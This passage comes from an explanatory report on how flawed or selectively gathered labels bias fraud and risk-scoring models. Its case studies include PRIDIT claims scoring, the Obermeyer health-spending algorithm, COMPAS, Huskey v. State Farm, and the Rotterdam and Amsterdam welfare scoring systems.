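PRIDIT does not use labels, so it avoids the problem of missing ones. *Fraud Classification Using Principal Component Analysis of RIDITs* (Brockett, Derrig and colleagues, 2002) introduced the method for motor injury claims. *aPRIDIT Unsupervised Classification with Asymmetric Valuation of Variable Discriminatory Worth* (Golden, Brockett and colleagues, 2019) sets out the calculation step by step.

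Experts first choose a list of red flags and decide which answer to each is the more suspicious. The method then gives each answer a number:

score = share of claims with a more suspicious answer − share with a less suspicious answer.

Suppose 10 per cent of claims are marked "yes" on a yes-or-no flag, and "yes" is the more suspicious answer. Each answer's score is the share of claims with a more suspicious answer minus the share with a less suspicious one, so "yes" scores 0 − 0.90 = −0.90 and "no" scores 0.10 − 0 = +0.10. Negative scores indicate suspicion, and the average over all claims is zero. If 60 per cent of claims were marked "yes", "yes" would score only −0.40, so a rare flag counts for more when it appears.

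The method first adds up each claim's scores. It then compares each flag with these totals and gives more weight to flags that tend to be present when the total is suspicious. It recalculates the totals with the new weights and repeats these steps until the weights stop changing. Golden and colleagues prove that the final weights are the first principal component of the scores. For a fixed overall size, these weights spread the claims' totals out as widely as possible.

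This step gives more weight to flags that tend to appear together, as an example with three flags shows. Each flag is present in 10 per cent of claims. Flags A and B appear together in 8 per cent of claims, while flag C is unrelated to either. All three start with equal weight. C has 56 per cent of the weight of A or B after one round, 32 per cent after two, and eventually none. C would lose its weight even if it were the only flag connected with fraud.

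PRIDIT therefore measures whatever the flags have most in common. If experts have chosen the flags well, that may be fraud. But A and B might also appear together because both are common in rural accidents, and the method can't distinguish the two cases. All its information about fraud comes from the experts who chose the flags and decided which answers were suspicious. If they score one flag in the wrong direction, the method can correct it by giving that flag a negative weight, but only if the other flags are scored in the right direction.

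Golden and colleagues tried the method on the same 1,995 Spanish claims, using 18 flags. The two largest weights, 0.659 and 0.601, went to flags that recorded the region of the accident. Both flags appear to come from the same division of Spain into three zones, which Ayuso and Guillén describe, so they would be related by definition. The smallest weight, 0.018, went to the flag for a suspicious report or unusual circumstances, which Golden and colleagues list among the flags that an insurer could stop recording. Ayuso and Guillén, who used the fraud labels, found that the description of the accident was one of the most informative signs of fraud.

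These results do not show which method is right about suspicious stories. The insurer may have pressed claimants harder when their stories sounded odd, and so obtained more admissions. In that case, the labels would overstate how strongly an odd story indicates fraud.

The evidence that PRIDIT works comes from comparing it with human judgements or with labels that depend on them. Brockett and colleagues write that it costs less than using human investigators or adjusters "but with similar outcomes", which is a claim about agreement with people. They also suggest using PRIDIT's weights to validate other models, but a model that passed that test might only have found the same pattern among the flags.

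Golden and colleagues compared PRIDIT's classifications with the Spanish insurer's labels, which they treat as reliable because many claimants had admitted fraud. An admission is good evidence that the claimant committed fraud, but the insurer sought admissions only when it already strongly suspected fraud, and the label "honest" has no comparable support. The table also includes Ayuso and Guillén's results for the logit model that allows for missed frauds.

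| | PRIDIT | Logit model allowing for missed frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled frauds flagged | 740 of 997 (74%) | 777 of 997 (78%) |
| Claims labelled honest but flagged | 405 of 998 (41%) | 300 of 998 (30%) |
| Overall agreement with the labels | 67% | 74% |

The logit model did better on both kinds of claim, but it had the advantage of being fitted to these labels. Golden and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which PRIDIT flagged 74 per cent of the labelled frauds and an ordinary logistic regression flagged 70 per cent. The regression agreed with the labels more often overall, on 73 per cent of claims, so it must have flagged far fewer of the claims labelled honest than PRIDIT did, about 24 per cent.

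PRIDIT flagged so many claims because it treated every negative total as fraud. The totals always average zero, so this cut-off does not depend on how common fraud is. An insurer that knows the fraud rate from another source can instead flag that share of claims, starting with the most suspicious. If it only needs a ranking, it can do without the rate, but it still needs investigated claims to check the ranking.

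### When a model's own flags become labels

A company can also fill gaps in its labels with an earlier model's decisions. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, simulated the consequences with real data on more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, about 1 per cent of them fraudulent. Here, unlike in insurance, the missing labels are those of rejected applications. A bank that rejects an application as fraudulent never finds out whether the applicant was honest, whereas any fraud in an account it opens eventually comes to light.

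Pombal and colleagues say that companies commonly use rejected applications as examples of fraud when they train the next model. To imitate this, they trained a first model on three months of correct labels, then moved forward a month at a time and trained new ones. The "fraud" labels for later models included every application that an earlier model had flagged, as well as the frauds it had missed. At each step they set the cut-off so that the false-positive rate appeared to be 5 per cent on the most recent labels available to the bank, then calculated the real rate from the correct labels.

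The real rate at which a bank wrongly rejects honest applicants can rise while the measured rate stays the same. Suppose a bank receives applications from 99,000 honest people and its first model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, or 4,950, whose applications are then labelled "fraud". If the next model rejects the same kinds of applicant, the bank counts those rejections as correct. It can then reject another 5 per cent of the remaining 94,050 honest applicants before the measured rate reaches 5 per cent, which brings the real rate to 9.75 per cent. If every later model repeats all the earlier mistakes and adds new ones at the same rate, the real rate reaches 18.5 per cent with the fourth model, while the measured rate is still 5 per cent.

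In the simulation, the real rate roughly tripled between the first and last steps. Among older applicants it rose from 8 to 30 per cent. The gap between age groups also widened, and the bank would not have noticed. Setting separate cut-offs to equalise the groups' measured rates did not reliably prevent this, because the measurements used the same faulty labels. Discarding older training data seemed to bring the measured and real rates closer together, but it widened the gap between the groups.

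An insurer that investigates each flagged claim independently has some protection, because an investigator can clear the claimant. It loses that protection if it records a refused claim as fraud whenever the claimant gives up, or if its investigators tend to accept the model's flags. Unflagged claims are a further problem, because an insurer that pays a false claim may never find out, whereas the bank in the simulation eventually discovered the frauds it had let through.

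## Studies that compare the training label with a better measure of the target

The bank in that simulation eventually learned which of the accounts it had opened were fraudulent. Researchers in medicine and criminal justice have sometimes had a similar advantage. They had both the label that someone had used, or could have used, to train a model and something closer to the target, so they could measure how much the two differed.

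### Health spending in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complicated medical needs. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to predict who needs one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a patient's insurance records from one year, but not the patient's race, to predict their medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

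The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They measured the target, illness, mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The true gap may be larger, because a chronic condition enters the records only after someone has diagnosed it.

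Comparing the predictions with the label, spending, would have revealed almost no difference in accuracy between Black and white patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to a clinic, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. The spending figures were correct, but low spending often meant that a Black patient had received less care, not that they needed less.

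To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models that differed only in their labels. The table describes the patients outside the training set whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

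| Training label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models selected patients who were both expensive to treat and ill, and a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group selected.

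The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the label to an index that combined health and spending, but kept the same features and training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

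Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. Other things also affected enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attended, but the result suggests that insurers should be wary of relying on an adjuster to catch a model's mistakes.

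Spending is a proxy, not an expert's opinion, so this is only indirect evidence for the inheritance claim. But it shows how a model can reproduce a systematic gap between label and target even when its inputs leave out the characteristic that the gap depends on. An insurer could create a similar gap by training a model on the money its investigations saved, if poorer claimants accept low offers because they can't afford to wait.

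### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

Expert judgements can also fall short of what their users want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that automates a radiologist. The software predicts the diagnosis that a radiologist gives in the moment, but its users want the one that the radiologist would reach on reflection. But even careful reflection will not help if the profession's grading scale leaves something out.

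In a 2021 study, five researchers, two of whom had also studied the spending label, tested this possibility with knee X-rays. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades may miss damage that is visible on the X-ray.

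The team trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from an X-ray. They used images from 2,877 patients for training and development, and from 1,295 others for testing. Among the test patients, the average pain scores of Black and other patients differed by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. The difference was 9.7 points after adjusting for the radiologists' grade, and 6.1 after adjusting for the network's prediction instead. The grades therefore accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap and the network's predictions for 43 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 33 to 56 per cent). The predictions also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the grades did.

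The network's predictions were also better than the radiologists' grades among patients of the same race. This suggests that it had found signs of pain in the knee itself, and was not just recognising a patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers could not identify those signs. When they removed all the Black patients from the training set, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included Black patients.

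Pain is closer to what a patient cares about than a grade is, but it is not a direct measure of damage. The network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 per cent for the grades. The researchers also trained the network to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other features of the X-rays, to guide it towards medically meaningful patterns. The main comparison was with the grades themselves, not with a network trained only on them. Such a network would probably not learn a sign of damage that radiologists ignore, but this is an inference from theory.

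### Defendants whom judges kept in jail

To decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, an American judge has to predict what the defendant would do if released. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) calls this prediction intrinsically difficult even for experienced judges, partly because people handle probabilities badly. A modeller could use either the judges' decisions or released defendants' later behaviour as the label.

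The main model in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. According to a Bureau of Justice Assistance digest of the research, also titled *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the risk of failing to appear is the only legal basis for bail decisions in New York City cases that do not involve a felony. In the working paper's simulation, following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.8 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0 per cent without increasing crime. Since the model predicted failure to appear, "crime" here should not be read as simply a count of new offences.

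These results are subject to the problem of selective labels, because the simulated policy would release some defendants whom the judges had jailed. If the judges had jailed them for a good reason that the data did not record, such as evasive answers, a model trained on the released defendants would underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. A method called contraction starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released, then hypothetically jails those the model ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches that of strict judges.

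| Out of 100 defendants | Lenient judges | Lenient judges, then the model | Strict judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Failed to appear | 14 | 9 | 11 |

The model chose ten more people to jail, five of whom had failed to appear. The strict judges jailed ten more people than the lenient ones but prevented only three failures to appear. Every figure in the table comes from defendants whom a judge released, so the comparison does not require guessing what the jailed defendants would have done.

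Contraction can directly test a model only if it jails more people than lenient judges do. It also keeps the lenient judges' own choices of whom to jail, so if they are unusually good at spotting the most dangerous defendants, the model will get credit for their skill. An insurer could use the method only if it assigned claims to investigators more or less at random and some investigators investigated far more claims than others. Those who investigated the most would take the place of the lenient judges, because an insurer learns the truth about the claims it investigates, not the ones it lets through.

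Another objection is that a judge may have aims that the label leaves out. For example, someone who would certainly appear in court might still be violent. Kleinberg and colleagues report that crime fell in every category in their simulation, including violent crime, and that the simulated policy could reduce the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. These results make it harder to explain the judges' decisions by a concern about violence or racial disparities, though a judge could have other aims.

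Rambachan developed a test for mistakes in judges' decisions that works without knowing how a judge weighs a wrongful release against an unnecessary detention. He analysed 758,027 New York City decisions and found that those of at least 32 per cent of judges were "inconsistent with expected utility maximization", according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Roughly, this means that accurate predictions and a stable weighing of the two mistakes could not together explain what those judges did. The remaining judges may also have made mistakes, because the test detects only decisions that no such weighing would justify.

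The model trained on the judges' own decisions is the most relevant to the ceiling claim. In the 2018 version of the research, Kleinberg and colleagues report that this "predicted judge" performed better than the real judges, and conclude that judges lost more through inconsistency than they gained from information missing from the data, such as a defendant's appearance. The study measured performance against defendants' behaviour rather than a judge's opinion, so it is better evidence against the ceiling claim than the experiments that relied on diagnoses or staff ratings.

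Inconsistent decisions can also help a model that is trained on outcomes. If recruiters always reject applicants from obscure universities, an employer never learns how well such people would have worked. If recruiters occasionally let one through by chance, a model can learn from the result. According to *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, a study of hiring, the more biased people are, the less inconsistent their decisions need to be for a model to improve on them. But eliminating the bias completely would take extreme conditions, so a model is more likely to reduce it than remove it.

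### Patients whom doctors did not test

Emergency doctors face a decision much like an insurer's when they choose which patients to test for a heart attack. The test shows whether a patient had one, but only for the patients who are tested. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on test results and compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. They found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who benefited little from the test, and failed to test some patients whose risk was predictably high.

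The first mistake is easy to establish because the low-risk patients had test results. For the untested patients, the researchers checked later health records and found that those with high predicted risk often went on to have serious heart problems or die. This is weaker evidence than a test result, because a doctor might reasonably decide not to test a patient who is too frail for treatment, and that patient might die soon afterwards.

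The researchers therefore also compared shifts. Some emergency teams test more patients than others, and a patient's team depends largely on when the patient happens to arrive. If high-risk patients do better when the team on shift tests more people, frailty is unlikely to be the reason, because frail patients arrive during both kinds of shift. The comparison supported the conclusion that doctors were testing too few high-risk patients, but it assumes that the shifts differ in little else that affects survival.

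The doctors' errors were partly systematic, because they relied on too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained to predict whom doctors test would probably learn the same emphasis. Adjusters might be making a similar mistake if they investigate claims that are reported late but overlook staged collisions with perfect paperwork. Insurers have no later event, comparable to a patient's heart attack, that would reveal the fraud their adjusters missed.

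### When the recorded outcome misses what experts see

Organisations often discard expert judgements once they have an outcome to train on. In child welfare, this can make a model worse. Hotline workers in the United States decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to a home visit. To help them, some models predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, argue that this label is too narrow. A child may be in danger even if the right response is to support the family, for example when a parent misuses drugs. If workers followed a model that predicted only removals, they might overlook such children, and families might come to see every visit as a threat.

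The researchers propose using the experts' decisions as labels where experts are consistent and the recorded outcome everywhere else. This would be easy if several workers had assessed each call, but normally only one has. Their solution estimates consistency indirectly:

1. Train a model to predict whether a worker will send a call for investigation.
2. Find the calls for which this model is very sure of the answer.
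3. Estimate how much each worker's past decisions influenced each of those predictions.
4. Treat a prediction as evidence of consistency only if it is robust, meaning that it does not depend on one worker or a very small group.

The third step uses influence functions, a mathematical shortcut for estimating how a trained model would change if some of its training cases counted for less. Suppose workers sent 196 of 200 similar calls for investigation. If 40 workers each handled five of the calls, leaving out any one worker's calls would barely change the prediction. If one night-shift worker handled 190, the prediction would depend almost entirely on that person, and what looked like agreement among workers would be one person's habit. The method can therefore be used even when workers handle different kinds of call.

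De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers consistently treated some calls as high-risk that a model trained on removals did not. Combining the workers' judgments with the removal labels significantly improved the model's precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, for the children in these calls. The researchers acknowledge that experts are often inconsistent, but their method needs experts to agree only on some kinds of case.

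The combined labels also help with the selective labels problem. If workers never investigate a certain kind of call, no outcome exists for any of those calls, and reweighting the investigated ones cannot replace the missing information. The method can instead use the workers' consistent decision not to investigate as the label. This is sensible if they know from experience that such calls are harmless, but if they are wrong, the model learns their mistake.

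The method's main weakness is that one cannot tell from the historical decisions whether experts who agree are all right or share a false belief, such as the adjusters' view of low-speed collisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the inferred decisions favour some demographic groups over others, but say the check is not conclusive. A difference between groups might reflect a real difference in risk, and equal rates across groups would not reveal a mistaken belief about low-speed collisions, which could harm every group equally.

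For an insurer, the method would make most sense with a label that is reliable but narrow, such as a conviction. Investigators might agree that certain staged collisions are fraudulent even though prosecutors seldom take them to court. Using the investigators' agreement as the label could include these cases. The insurer would still need a random audit to check whether the investigators were right.

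### Assumptions that connect a proxy to its target

The hotline example has three problems. Removal is an incomplete measure of danger, and the authorities record an outcome mainly for families they visit. The visit may also protect the child. If it does, a model trained on what happened afterwards might learn that the family was never dangerous.

Guerdan and colleagues make such assumptions explicit with causal diagrams, in which each arrow means that one thing influences another. A diagram for the hotline would have arrows from the danger to the removal, from the worker's decision to whether anybody records an outcome, and from the visit to what happens later. Leaving out the last arrow means assuming that visits never help. The modeller can use the diagram to see which assumptions to check, but not to learn whether they are true.

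The same exercise helps an insurer that records a claim as fraud when the claimant withdraws it. Someone who draws an arrow from investigation to withdrawal will at least know to check how often honest claimants withdraw.

### How small label biases change findings about fairness

Researchers also use labels to test whether a model treats groups fairly. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that COMPAS more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk. The data recorded arrests rather than offences, and *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how the results would change if some people reoffended without being caught.

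Such errors are likely to differ by race for some crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrested Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. Limited evidence suggests that differences in policing matter much less for violent crime.

Their method assumes how many hidden reoffenders there are, but not who they are. It then calculates the best and worst error rates that the tool could have. An invented example has 1,000 white defendants, of whom police rearrested 400. As in ProPublica's data for white defendants, the tool misses 48 per cent of those rearrested and wrongly flags 23 per cent of the others. Now suppose that 100 of the 600 people without a new arrest had reoffended.

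| | Measured against arrests | If the tool rated all 100 as low-risk | If the tool rated all 100 as high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders missed | 192 of 400 (48%) | 292 of 500 (58%) | 192 of 500 (38%) |
| Others wrongly flagged | 138 of 600 (23%) | 138 of 500 (28%) | 38 of 500 (8%) |

The labels are wrong for only 10 per cent of people, yet the true miss rate could be anywhere from 38 to 58 per cent and the true rate of false accusations anywhere from 8 to 28 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, but the arrest data cannot rule them out. The labels for claim A were likewise consistent with very different fraud rates.

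Fogliato and colleagues applied the calculation to a common defence of COMPAS, that its error rates differ between the races only because Black defendants reoffend more often. They treated the arrest data for Black defendants as correct and assumed that 12 per cent of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. For most ways of distributing these hidden reoffenders between high and low scores, the differences in error rates grew. They also proved that, given the error rates for white defendants, correcting the labels in this way could not bring both rates closer to those for Black defendants.

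To make the mathematics easier to follow, the researchers assume that only white defendants' labels are wrong, and they show how to remove this assumption. Their main analysis also leaves out wrongful arrests. The results therefore show how much any estimate of COMPAS's unfairness depends on an unknown number, but they are not such an estimate themselves.

An insurer would have the same problem if it used its investigators' verdicts to compare how often a model wrongly flags claimants in two regions. If the investigators missed more fraud in one region, some of the claimants who seemed wrongly flagged there would have committed fraud, and the insurer could not learn how many by collecting more verdicts from the same investigators. A random audit in each region could narrow the range of possible numbers if the auditors did not share the investigators' mistakes.

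## Fraud-scoring systems in use: audits, journalism and lawsuits

Insurers publish very little about the fraud models they use on real claimants. Outsiders know more about models that score welfare applicants and taxpayers, partly because journalists have obtained code and test results under freedom of information laws. The best-documented dispute involving an insurer is a lawsuit that no court has yet decided.

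### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, in December 2022 over its handling of her hail damage claim. Riian Wynn joined the case the following March, and the two women want to represent Black policyholders in six Midwestern states. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that State Farm uses algorithms to predict which claims might be fraudulent and how much scrutiny each one needs, and that these tools subject Black homeowners to more paperwork and longer delays.

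Their statistical evidence is a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov, which covered 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders.

| Policyholder's experience | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| State Farm asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The gap in paperwork is unlikely to be due to chance. If both groups were random samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 9 to 27 percentage points. But the complaint gives only raw percentages, so differences in the type or size of the damage might explain some of it. The survey also covered only how State Farm treated people and didn't measure how any software scored them.

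Wynn's own experience is a closer comparison because the same storm tore the roof covering off her townhouse and the one next door, whose white owner also had a State Farm policy. Wynn alleges that her claim took about three months longer to settle than her neighbour's and that State Farm covered less of the damage. But one pair of claims can't show what usually happens, or whether an algorithm or an employee caused the delay.

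No public document establishes what label State Farm's tools learned from, or whether they learned from labels at all. Huskey and Wynn allege that the tools use racially biased historical data, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge. They also cite a warning from the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." If an insurer investigates Black claimants more often, it will find more fraud among them and may then investigate them even more. This feedback can occur even when every investigator's verdict is correct.

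They also allege that State Farm once paid $30 million to former clients because it had sent policyholders who used certain lawyers, most of them Jewish, to a special fraud unit. If an insurer recorded such referrals as fraud, some labels could be wrong, and a model trained on them could learn to treat a lawyer's name as a warning sign. There is no public evidence that State Farm trained a model on these referrals.

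In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed parts of the case but allowed a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed. Such a claim concerns a policy's unequal effects and does not require proof of intent to discriminate. She wrote that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). Her *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explains that a court accepts a plaintiff's factual allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling did not decide whether the connection exists.

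In February 2024 another judge, Sunil Harjani, limited the first phase of discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to algorithmic tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from straightforward ones. He noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". His order appears in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused most of the plaintiffs' request for further disclosure, according to the court's *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025).

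Discovery was still under way in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's latest summary. The summary lists no relief, no winner and no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The law may also change, because in January 2026 the US housing department proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact rules and leaving the matter to the courts, according to National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026). The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so withdrawing the rules would not by itself end the case.

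In another lawsuit, Connectors Realty Group alleges that State Farm presumes fraud when claims come from mostly Black zip codes in Illinois. Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024) reports that a judge refused to decide the case in State Farm's favour before trial. Carrier Management (2019) describes an earlier ruling that let similar allegations proceed, including an alleged remark that there was "a lot of fraud" on Chicago's South Side. Neither report connects the alleged belief to a model, but if adjusters held it and a model learned from their referrals, the labels would contain a systematic error that the model could reproduce from a claimant's address.

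The public record therefore does not settle whether wrong labels, the choice of claims to investigate, features that stand in for race, or the software's objective harmed Black policyholders. It does not yet establish that software was responsible.

### Insurance regulators

Regulators could demand the data that Huskey and Wynn lack, but so far they have mainly published warnings. In a 2022 bulletin that the plaintiffs quote, the California Department of Insurance said that insurers' greater use of algorithms and artificial intelligence had led to more complaints of unfair discrimination. A year earlier, the Center for Economic Justice had complained to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, that nobody was paying attention to possible racial bias in claims settlement and anti-fraud work.

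The industry's standard-setting organisation has since begun piloting a tool for auditing AI discrimination, according to Insurify's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*. No regulator appears to have published the error rates of a named insurer's claims-fraud model. Such rates would be hard to interpret unless the regulator also said who decided which claims were fraudulent.

### Rotterdam's welfare scores

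Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam gave welfare recipients risk scores and investigated those with the highest scores. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the code, the training data and the model. The model had learned from the results of the city's past investigations, so city staff had supplied its labels. According to *rotterdam risk scores*, the journalists found that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

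Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

An outsider with access to a model can see which features raise a score, but not whether people with those features break the rules more often. Suppose poor Dutch raises a recipient's score. People who struggle with the language might make more mistakes on forms, investigators might have judged them more harshly, or the city might have investigated them more often and so recorded more violations. The choice of features clearly mattered, since the model could use language skill directly. Someone would have to recheck the old investigations to find out whether the labels were also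 wrong. The city would need investigations of randomly chosen people to measure how its choice of whom to investigate affected the data.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications. The city wanted to use it to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of applications to reject, avoid bias and do better than caseworkers. When Lighthouse Reports asked for documents in 2023, the city released them immediately. It later ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them the totals, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

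The label "investigation-worthy" was a judgement about what to do with an application, not a finding of fraud. City staff had assigned it in past investigations, and the city admitted that their labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

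The city measured the model's errors in several ways. The table below compares applicants with and without Dutch nationality under the model's first version. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
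| False-accusation rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Applicants labelled investigation-worthy | 47% | 60% |

Among applicants whose applications were in order, the model was much more likely to flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people. But the flags it gave Dutch applicants were more often wrong. An imperfect model generally cannot equalise all these rates when the share of applications that merit investigation differs between groups. Amsterdam chose to equalise the rate in the second row so that each group would bear a similar burden of unjustified investigations.

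As with COMPAS, these rates depend on whether the labels were right. If staff had wrongly labelled 5 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the group's actual rate of false accusations could be between about 39 and 50 per cent.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

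Under the old process, the caseworkers who chose whom to investigate made different errors. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants appeared slightly less likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly investigated. Under the inheritance claim, Smart Check should have erred in the same direction as the caseworkers, but on nationality it erred in the opposite direction. Its bias may have come from which applications the city had previously investigated, from features that correlate with nationality, or from labels that differed from the caseworkers' later judgements.

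The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled investigation-worthy, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the reverse for the other applications. For example, if two groups are the same size and 60 per cent of one and 47 per cent of the other have the label, weights of about 0.89 and 1.14 on the labelled cases, and 1.16 and 0.88 on the others, bring both groups to 53.5 per cent. Features that merely indicate nationality are then less useful for predicting the label.

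Reweighting would help if the original difference came from prejudiced labels. If it reflected a real difference in how often applications needed investigation, the weights would make the training data less accurate. In either case, reweighting cannot identify which labels are wrong. On the test data, it removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. However, full-time parents were already more likely than people without children to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. Lighthouse Reports concludes that making the model fairer by nationality apparently made it less fair to parents.

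Amsterdam next tried the reweighted model on all incoming applications for about three months in 2023. Wrong flags were now 22 per cent more common for women than for men, and more common for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch ones. Both differences matched the direction of those in the old process, perhaps by coincidence. The model also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was abandoning the project. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the city's earlier claim that the model could choose applications to investigate better than staff could.

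One fairly clear cause of the extra investigations is that more than half of the training examples were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. If half of the training examples had the label, the true rate among new applicants was 7 per cent and nothing else had changed, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have only about a 9 per cent probability of being investigation-worthy. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low and that raising it could easily have solved this problem.

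The bias may have reversed because the applicants changed between the two tests, the reweighting overcorrected, or different staff judged the flags differently. A higher cut-off would not explain the reversal. The city could not compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot because the model had replaced them in the first screening. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it ran tests for the journalists.

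Amsterdam's problems therefore had at least two sources: the training data were a selected sample, and the model was trained to imitate a subjective screening decision. Wrong labels and correlated features may have made the problems worse, but the published results do not show by how much. Staff checked flagged applications more thoroughly than the rest, so the pilot also gives no reliable estimate of how many applications the model wrongly failed to flag.

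### Random tax audits in the United States

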